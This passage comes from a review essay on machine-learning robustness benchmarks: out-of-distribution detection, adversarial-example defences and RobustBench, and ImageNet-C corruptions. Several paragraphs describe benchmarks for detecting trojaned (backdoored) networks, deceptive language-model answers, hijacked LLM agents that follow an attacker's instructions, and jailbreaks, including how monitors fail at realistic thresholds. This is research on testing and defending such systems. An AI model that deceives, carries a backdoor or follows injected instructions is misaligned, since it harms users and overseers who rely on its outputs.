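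*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an early follow-up, ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and slightly changes each image to widen the gap between normal and anomalous scores. In its headline result, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of anomalies wrongly accepted as normal fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training instead. Their method shows the classifier a large, varied collection of outliers and teaches it to be unsure about them. Training minimises

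average of −log f_y(x) over normal examples + λ · average of H(U, f(x′)) over outliers

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct class y a low probability. The second term grows as the classifier's probabilities for an outlier x′ move away from U, which gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the ideal output for an outlier is 10% for each. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

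For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 million small web images, after the researchers had removed those also in CIFAR. They tested the classifier on other kinds of anomalies. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies, the share of normal images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. A classifier of house numbers trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could also flag emojis. Random noise did not work as a source of outliers, because the classifier memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other anomalies.

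These false-alarm figures are not comparable with ODIN's, although papers call both the false positive rate at 95%. ODIN's figure is the share of anomalies accepted as normal, while the Outlier Exposure figure is the share of normal images flagged as anomalies.

The datasets also varied so much from paper to paper that it was hard to tell which methods worked. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put more than 30 methods into one codebase. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to 40 methods and to tests on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The project's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), hosts leaderboards for six benchmarks. Researchers still use the same dataset pairs. For instance, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a new method's scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and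 two versions of ImageNet.

The table gives some of the AUROC results, in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues. "Near" anomalies, such as CIFAR-100 objects shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, are hard to detect. "Far" anomalies, such as digits or textures, are easier. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of similar training examples. ASH discards most of the signals in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest.

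| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On ImageNet, seven years of new scoring rules had improved on the baseline by about two points for near anomalies and more than ten points for far anomalies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far anomalies. They got the best result on near anomalies, 82.2%, by combining ASH with a classifier trained on artificially altered photographs, a training technique other researchers had developed for a different purpose.

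### Scores that depended on the test

Some of the early dataset pairs were too easy. Two popular sets of anomalies consisted of resized images with visible artefacts that a detector could use to identify them. Zhang and colleagues left these two sets out. Other pairs have since saturated. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues report that the best detector on a widely used set of plant photographs reaches an AUROC of 99.8%.

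Researchers also tuned methods on the same anomalies they used for testing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich pointed out in 2018 that ODIN's settings were tailored to each source of anomalies, which is impossible for anomalies that have not yet appeared. When Zhang and colleagues tuned ODIN on anomalies separate from those in the tests, it did worse than the baseline on three of the four tests in the table. Zhang and colleagues also used different networks and datasets from the original paper, so tuning may not explain the whole change. The first version of OpenOOD had a similar fault, because some categories of anomaly appeared in both the training and the test data.

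ASH ranks first on ImageNet but trails the baseline by more than 12 points on CIFAR-10. Such reversals are common. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three well-known methods, including the baseline and ODIN, on 16 dataset pairs and found that none was inherently better. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied 56 classifiers and found that the particular pairing of classifier and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance. This is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to guide research, because a researcher who follows an anomaly-detection leaderboard may be improving a method that works only on that leaderboard's data. ImageNet's rankings, by contrast, carried over to new photographs and even to new classes.

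Some supposed anomalies were also normal. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the anomaly sets commonly used with ImageNet. In the sample from Places, a set of scenes, 59.5% of the images contained something from ImageNet's classes. For example, Places had a "hayfield" category, although "hay" is an ImageNet class.

Such errors penalise better classifiers. In one test image, a fruit bat hangs in front of some oranges. The bat is a true anomaly, but "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges, and the test counted this as a missed anomaly. A weaker one guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for a detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced these sets with NINCO, 5,879 images that they checked one by one. Even on clean data, many newer detectors did not consistently beat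 the 2016 baseline.

The opposite mistake is to call a class anomalous after training the system on it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this in a test on scanned documents, where a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as anomalous, but the detector had been trained on memos as normal examples. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. He then looked for signs of the same mistake in 24 standard dataset pairs. Only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 looked suspicious, which he attributes to the difficulty of that pair. The mistake seems to be rare in established benchmarks.

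Rozumnyi and colleagues built a new test from labelling errors in ImageNet. It contains 655 photographs that belong to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes, such as one of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that was mislabelled as an electric ray. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the best of 21 detectors on one strong classifier also accepted 65% of these anomalies, compared with 1.2% for the best detector on the plant photographs.

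### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better datasets would not be enough, because a classifier learns only the features needed to tell its own classes apart, and these may not include whatever makes an anomaly different. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two overlapped almost completely. A detector that measured distances between those representations had an AUROC of 0.537.

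The 2016 baseline has a related problem: it measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. The classifier can be unsure about a normal photograph that shows two ImageNet objects, yet confident about a picture from an unknown class. When every normal image had several correct labels, such detectors separated normal images from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much better any detector could do with the same internal representations. They trained a simple classifier on images labelled as normal or anomalous, labels a real detector would not have. Even with one of the largest vision models available, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard ImageNet test, and existing detectors did worse. The shortfall shrank very slowly as models got larger.

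A detector can instead model the normal data and flag values that are unlikely under the model, but Li and colleagues show with a simple example that this can fail even when the model is accurate. Suppose normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the normal data assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is much more likely to be an anomaly, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A wildly inaccurate model, centred far below zero, assigns lower likelihood to higher values and reaches 0.92. Doing better reliably requires some information about what the anomalies look like.

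They also have a practical objection to Outlier Exposure. It improved detection on most of their tests with new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. In many uses, people would rather have a system that classifies a noisy photograph correctly than one that flags it. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar conflict when they added corrupted and restyled pictures of familiar objects to the normal images. The baseline's AUROC for near anomalies on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points.

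In later work, Balachandran replies that some failures come from badly built tests and disappear when someone fixes the test, as with the memos. But in 19 settings without that fault, he too found that a classifier trained on labelled anomalies could identify them much better than any detector trained only on normal data.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' results suggest that newer models often contain the necessary information. They tested models trained on pictures paired with text, which can compare an image with any written label. The best model missed only 6% of the anomalies when given their correct names, such as "Denison barb", and about 51% when given names that a language model had guessed in advance. Li and colleagues' main point still holds, since the detector did well only with information about the anomalies, but a list of plausible names is easier to get than examples of everything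 that might go wrong.

Such models also make it less clear what counts as an anomaly. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tests 37 of them and argues that a fixed list of classes no longer describes what a model can recognise. It still finds widespread difficulty with unfamiliar concepts.

A detector that is poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs may still give some warning of bad predictions, which is often what a user wants to know. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. The detectors' average AUROC for recognising unfamiliar materials was close to chance. The benchmark also measures whether a model makes smaller errors if it declines to answer on the inputs that a detector rates most anomalous. A score of 0 means no better than declining at random, and 1 means always declining on the worst errors first. Every detector reported had a median above 0, and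 the weakest averaged 0.14.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC compares one anomaly with one normal input, but in use, normal inputs usually outnumber anomalies by a huge margin. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 95% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs. A million inputs then include 100 anomalies, of which it catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

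95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2%. A person who checked every alarm would look at more than 500 inputs to find one anomaly.

This detector would be excellent by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width. But for half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about one normal input in 10,500 while still catching 95% of anomalies.

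Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the share of alarms that are real. But that figure depends on the proportion of anomalies the builder puts in the test. The Outlier Exposure tests had one anomaly for every five normal examples, far more than most systems would encounter.

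Two tests with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly at a threshold someone would use in practice. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs, the best AUROC was 84.2%, slightly higher than the 83.3% on an older set of anomalies. Yet when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images, the best detector missed 65% of the mislabelled photographs and only 48% of the older anomalies.

False alarms are a severe problem for surveillance video, which produces a constant stream of mostly normal images. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) set detectors to catch 90% of anomalous frames and found a median of about 31,931 false alarms an hour. When training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was still 26,406.

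### From strange images to misbehaving models

The same scoring method can apply to whole models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a network during training that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a photograph. A benchmark builder can test trojan detectors by training a collection of clean and trojaned networks and having each detector give every network a suspicion score. AUROC is then the probability that a random trojaned network scores higher than a random clean one. Every test example is an entire network, so a large test set takes a lot of computation to build, and the score covers only the kinds of trojan that the builder thought of planting.

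Dishonesty is harder to label because a language model's false answer may be a simple mistake. A benchmark builder therefore also needs evidence that the model could have answered correctly. Otherwise, a detector could score highly by finding errors without identifying which ones were deceptive.

Other benchmarks test whether a monitor can spot a fault while a system is acting. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses a program that has learned to land a simulated spacecraft. It introduces nine kinds of anomaly, such as a stuck control, and compares eight detectors. The detectors easily caught corrupted observations. The strongest detector for changes in the simulation's physics was slow to raise the alarm, a delay that AUROC does not measure.

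Attacks on language models are rare, which causes the same difficulty as in the example of one anomaly in 10,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) concerns detectors for language models that use software tools and may start following an attacker's instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every real one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only about one in 250 of its alerts would be real. A second detector had a better AUROC, 0.936, but caught 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%. A much simpler detector, based on word frequencies, was the only one in the comparison whose alerts were mostly real at the 2% rate. It was nearly perfect on data similar to its training data, but that is the easiest condition for a detector.

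A small change in the threshold can matter just as much. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that examine a language model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety rules. For one family of jailbreaks against Llama 2, a detector caught 11% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With another model, Mistral, the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the sample of reference prompts the detector used for comparison. Depending on the sample, the detector caught anywhere from none to all of the attacks in that family, while its overall AUROC remained fairly stable.

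## Adversarial robustness since 2017: when the test must include an attacker

People who build anomaly-detection benchmarks usually choose the anomalies before they know which detectors will be tested. An attacker instead looks for inputs that one particular system gets wrong. In image recognition, the standard case is the adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person but is mislabeled by a classifier. Neural networks' vulnerability to such examples, which researchers reported in 2013, is severe. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for the problem, includes for comparison an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker can make small changes to them.

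### Why no fixed set of images can measure it

The usual rule for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker raise or lower every brightness value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that budget. For n test images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ

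where f is the classifier, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its correct label, δ a change to the image, and Δ the set of all changes within the budget. This is a worst-case measure. If a single allowed change fools the classifier, the image counts as an error, even if the classifier copes with all the others.

A benchmark builder cannot collect the damaging changes in advance, because a change that fools one network may not fool another, and a developer who had the altered images could train on them. Nobody can try every change either. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values, and with up to 17 choices for each, the number of possible versions has nearly 3,800 digits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general.

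Researchers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for damaging changes, and count the images on which it fails. That count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack fools the model on 40 images out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 60%, but a better attack might fool it on 70, so a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is.

Some researchers compute a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed change can fool the network. One network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But that network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For networks not trained with such proofs in mind, the proven figure is often far too low to be useful.

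### The 2017 challenge and two rounds of failed defences

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the worst case into training. Ordinary training looks for the network settings θ that make the average penalty L small. Theirs solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most damaging change to an image x, and the outer part adjusts the network to give the correct label y anyway. In practice, a program alters each training image this way during training, which researchers call adversarial training. The best networks reached 89% under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. They had to be much larger than networks that only classify unaltered images.

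Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". They published their code and challenged other researchers to break the two networks. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack has since fallen by only about two percentage points, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%.

Most of its rivals did much worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical proof. They broke six of the defences completely and one partly. The two they did not break were the method of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related one.

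All seven defences disrupted the calculations that standard attacks use to search for damaging changes, but the damaging changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues therefore argue that a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is finished by somebody who knows how it works. They compare this to a final evaluation on test data. They also point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

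Researchers took the advice. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The table gives some results from both studies.

| Year of study | Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, as published | After a suitable attack |
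|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Clean the image with a generative model first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | Re-encode brightness values, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| 2020 | Keep only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Combine several networks through an error-correcting code | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% |
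| 2020 | Train a group of networks to differ from one another | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 0% |
| 2020 | Blend the image with other images | CIFAR-10 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Some of these additions barely helped, and others reduced robustness. Blending added little more than one percentage point to the last defence, whose network scored 42.5% without it. Re-encoding the brightness values left an adversarially trained network at 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

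Tramèr and colleagues attributed the 2020 failures to method rather than a lack of technology. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence, without considering what the new one would require. They accepted the 2020 results in every case but one, where they did not reply.

The 2018 study covered every defence of its kind at one conference, so its figure of seven out of nine fairly represents the defences there. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate across the field. Still, expert reviewers had accepted all of these papers, and most already included an adaptive attack, so a reader in 2020 could not easily tell which defences worked.

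### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a partial remedy in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their program, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks with the same settings on every network, so researchers cannot weaken the test by choosing bad settings. An image counts as correct only if it survives all four. Suppose two attacks each make a network misclassify 40 of 100 images, with 30 images in common. Averaging the two results gives an accuracy of 60%, but the attacks together cause errors on 50 images, so the worst-case accuracy is 50%.

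RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. An earlier website, RobustML, relied on volunteers to attack each new defence, and too few did. RobustBench's organisers run the evaluation themselves, and anyone who submits a defence must share the trained network and a public paper about it. By the 2021 version of their paper, Croce and colleagues had more than 120 evaluations, in a field with over 3,000 papers. Several published methods had almost no robustness, including one from ICLR 2020 which scored 0.26%. The site also ranks networks by their average score on ordinary image corruptions, which involve no attacker.

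An automatic test is hard to reconcile with the main conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues, that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues partly address this by restricting which defences can enter. They exclude networks that answer with some randomness, networks that run their own search for every image, and networks whose outputs give standard attacks no useful information. Defences of these types often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The restrictions may keep out a good idea, but Croce and colleagues accept that risk to get meaningful scores.

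They also invite outsiders to attack the listed networks and publish, next to the AutoAttack figure, the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack prints a warning if an attack with limited information about the network does clearly better than those with full access, which should not happen. The warning came from one case, a network that used the defence in the table's fourth row. Its paper reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5% and a simple adapted attack reduced to 7.4%.

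Outside attacks have changed the top of the leaderboard. In 2024, a method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the CIFAR-10 record, but an adapted attack reduced its score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. For most of the leading entries, the two scores are identical or differ by less than a tenth of a point, although this may be partly because few people have tried to break them.

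Attackers can also overfit to the networks they test on. After the 2017 challenge, researchers tested new attacks mainly on the same few networks. On the CIFAR-10 network from that challenge, the best attack eventually beat the second best by 0.03 points, a difference that could easily come from tuning to that one network. RobustBench lets people download more than 80 networks, partly so that they can try an attack on many of them.

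### What raised the CIFAR-10 record

The record rose from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 73.71% for a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). That network was still the top entry in April 2026. The leaderboard lists each network's design and any added training images, so we can estimate roughly how much each contributed to the 29.7-point gain.

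| What changed | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods and a larger network, original images only (2017–2020) | 44.04% to 57.14% | 13.1 |
| 50 million synthetic training images, same network design (2020–2023) | 57.14% to 70.69% | 13.6 |
| Better use of about the same amount of computation (2024) | 70.69% to 71.59% | 0.9 |
| More computation (2024) | 71.59% to 73.71% | 2.1 |

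Most of the first gain came from better training methods rather than from size. TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on altered and unaltered images, reached 53.08% in 2019, although its test allowed the attacker very slightly smaller changes to the images. Later researchers reached 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022, using the same design as Mądry and colleagues and no added images.

The value of data is clearest in a pair of networks from 2020. One team trained the same large design with and without additional images, and got 65.87% and 57.14% accuracy under attack, respectively. Researchers later replaced the additional photographs with synthetic images, which image generators could produce in almost any quantity. The top network trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

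These categories overlap. Synthetic images are both an idea and a source of data, and they require computation because the training program has to attack each image before learning from it. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step under the usual procedure takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The 2024 networks used slightly better image generators than the 2023 one, so not all of the 0.9 points came from a better balance between network size and number of images.

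In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) separated the causes more directly by training 320 networks with different combinations of settings. Synthetic data, the training objective and network size best predicted robust accuracy. Computation alone helped very little. The best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times as much computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. However, they used at most a million synthetic images, and the 2024 record suggests that computation helps more when the number of images grows too.

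They also tried to reproduce a leading result of 63.58% and got 59.92%, despite carefully checking the code and settings. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the improvement from the 2023 network to the 2024 record. RobustBench can confirm that a particular trained network is as robust as its paper reports, but a second team that follows the same recipe may not get one as robust.

It is uncertain how much further the score can rise, because the test relies on small changes never altering the correct answer, and sometimes they do. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 altered images that the record network got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 is 90.46%. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed what the label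 said. In 39% of those, the alteration had produced a convincing picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

Without the invalid images, the record network scores 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small sample, but their result agrees with a separate forecast. Bartoldson et al. predicted, from how robustness had grown with network size and data, that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching the human figure by scale alone, even with unlimited data, would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The benchmark is far from saturated, but its practical ceiling is probably about ten points below 100%.

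### A useful simplification or a distraction?

Critics of this research complain that real attackers do not follow its rules. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter has no reason to keep every brightness value within 3% of the original. *Ares* (2022), which proposes a more realistic way to simulate attackers and defenders, calls the usual rules "unmotivating" for people who build working systems. It cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools for dealing with them and described such attacks as futuristic.

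Defenders of the simplification saw small changes as only part of the problem. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to a well-defined class of attackers a stepping stone to full resistance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a reason unrelated to security. Even where a network outperforms people on ordinary images, small changes can reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing, which suggests that it reaches its decisions very differently from a person. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A system that fails against an attacker who can make only small changes will also fail against one who can do more.

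The disagreement is then about whether progress under the narrow rule carries over to anything else, and the evidence is mixed. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on corrupted and newly collected versions of its images. But those networks were often more accurate on ordinary images too, which could explain the result. The adversarially trained network that Recht and colleagues tested on new photographs did no better than expected from its ordinary accuracy. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

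Robust training can make another safety score worse. Croce and colleagues used the 2016 baseline for anomaly detection on their CIFAR-10 networks, and found that those trained against the standard small changes were generally worse than an ordinary network at flagging unfamiliar images. Robust networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best have nearly closed this gap on CIFAR-10, but *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that it is still substantial on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

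The case for the narrow rule as protection is weak. It was more useful for holding researchers to their claims, because it was precise enough that an outsider could run a better attack and prove a published claim wrong. This happened to some twenty defences in two years. With a vaguer goal, such as resistance to realistic attackers, the researchers whose defences failed could have argued that the new attacks did not count.

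In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fear that the field is now losing this advantage. Their group includes Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who also worked on the 2020 study. The group calls small changes to images a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved after a decade of work. Many researchers have since moved to language models, where the group considers the problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but whether a piece of text is harmful depends on judgement and context. Language models also have no natural equivalent of the 3% budget, because developers want them to behave safely whatever anyone types.

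Robustness is harder to evaluate in language models than in image models. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful outputs that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, which can prevent other researchers from repeating an experiment. Automated searches find the worst inputs less reliably than human experts do, whereas the strongest attacks on image models were automated.

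Rando and colleagues report that the original evaluations of some language-model defences have already overestimated their robustness, as happened with images. A high refusal rate on a benchmark with a fixed list of harmful requests can likewise overstate how well a model is protected against someone who keeps trying new ones.

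## Corrupted images since 2018: ImageNet-C and its successors

Fog, camera shake or heavy file compression can make a vision system fail without anyone attacking it. Because these corruptions do not adapt to the network, researchers can test every system on the same fixed set of damaged images, which does not work for adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) introduced such a set, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. Their revised paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), added a companion, ImageNet-P.

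### Fifteen kinds of damage

ImageNet-C starts from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A program damages each image in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each kind of damage has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images. Most kinds imitate something that happens to real cameras. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and frost forms when ice crystals cover a lens. Because real fog varies, the program generates a different fog pattern for each image.

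A team could game such a test by damaging its training images in the same 15 ways. Earlier experiments had found that networks trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds. People can usually recognise a photograph seen through a new Instagram filter, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test networks for this ability. In their 2018 paper, they therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discouraged it and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it. They allowed other distortions in training and supplied four extra corruptions, such as spatter from rain or mud, for tuning a method before the real test.

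### Two measures that can disagree

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, gets 92.3% of images with impulse noise wrong but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where E(s, c) is the share of images the classifier gets wrong at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

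A second measure looks only at how much worse a classifier becomes when the images are damaged:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

Here E_clean is the classifier's error on undamaged images. The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to 80% on foggy ones, classifier A's from 20% to 50%, and classifier B's from 30% to 55%. A has the lower corruption error, at 50/80 = 0.63 against 55/80 = 0.69 for B. But B has the lower relative error, because its error rose by 25 points and A's by 30, while AlexNet's rose by 36.5. The relative errors are 25/36.5 = 0.68 for B and 30/36.5 = 0.82 for A.

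Corruption error measures how many mistakes a classifier makes on damaged images, so a classifier can score well by being better at recognising things in general. Relative error measures how much worse it does on damaged images than on clean ones. Corruption error is the better guide for choosing a system to use on a foggy road. Relative error is more useful for testing whether a new technique protects against fog in particular. But a classifier that gets nearly every clean image wrong can hardly do worse on damaged ones, so its relative error is close to a perfect 0.

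The first results, in the table, showed how far apart the two measures could be.

| Classifier | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet, but its relative mCE was slightly higher. On average, the corruptions raised AlexNet's error by about 35 points, to 79%, and ResNet-50's by about 37 points, to 61%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. The newer DenseNet and ResNeXt families of networks did better on both measures, and their larger versions did better still.

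ImageNet-P tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same while an image changes very slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is based on how often the answer changes between frames, again divided by AlexNet's figure, so a classifier can do well by being consistently wrong. When a picture gradually changed size, ResNet-18, a small network, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Surprisingly, a defence against adversarial examples that other researchers had already broken reduced changes of answer by 41% on a smaller version of the test.

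### AugMix

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried running a standard noise-removal program on images before classifying them, but this worsened ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. The program helped with noise but blurred fine detail in images with other kinds of damage. It might have seemed successful on a benchmark made only of noisy images.

Distorting the training images worked better. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) makes three copies of a photograph and alters each with one to three simple operations chosen at random, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels. It then blends the copies in random proportions and blends the result with the original. The final picture looks strange, but a person can still recognise it.

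The network sees the original and two of these blends together, and training minimises

L(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig; p_aug1; p_aug2)

L is the usual penalty for errors. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the network's three sets of probabilities are, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the original image but only 40% for a blend is penalized even if "dog" is its top prediction for both.

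Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix every operation that overlapped with the ImageNet-C corruptions, including noise, blur, and changes to contrast and brightness. AugMix still lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. On ImageNet-P, the rate of changed answers fell from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's rate. Most of the benefit came from random chains of operations, which cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0% in a test on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark. The rest of the method lowered it to 11.2%.

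The starting mCE of 80.6 is nearly four points higher than the 76.7 in the original benchmark paper for the same design with the same clean error. That gap is about a third of AugMix's improvement, so it is safest to compare mCE figures within a single paper.

DeepAugment followed about six months later. It passes each training image through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, and damages that network's internal calculations as it runs. Combined with AugMix, it lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6. ImageNet-C was working as a research target, since within two years people had found training methods that greatly improved the score and needed little compute.

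### Training distortions that resemble the test

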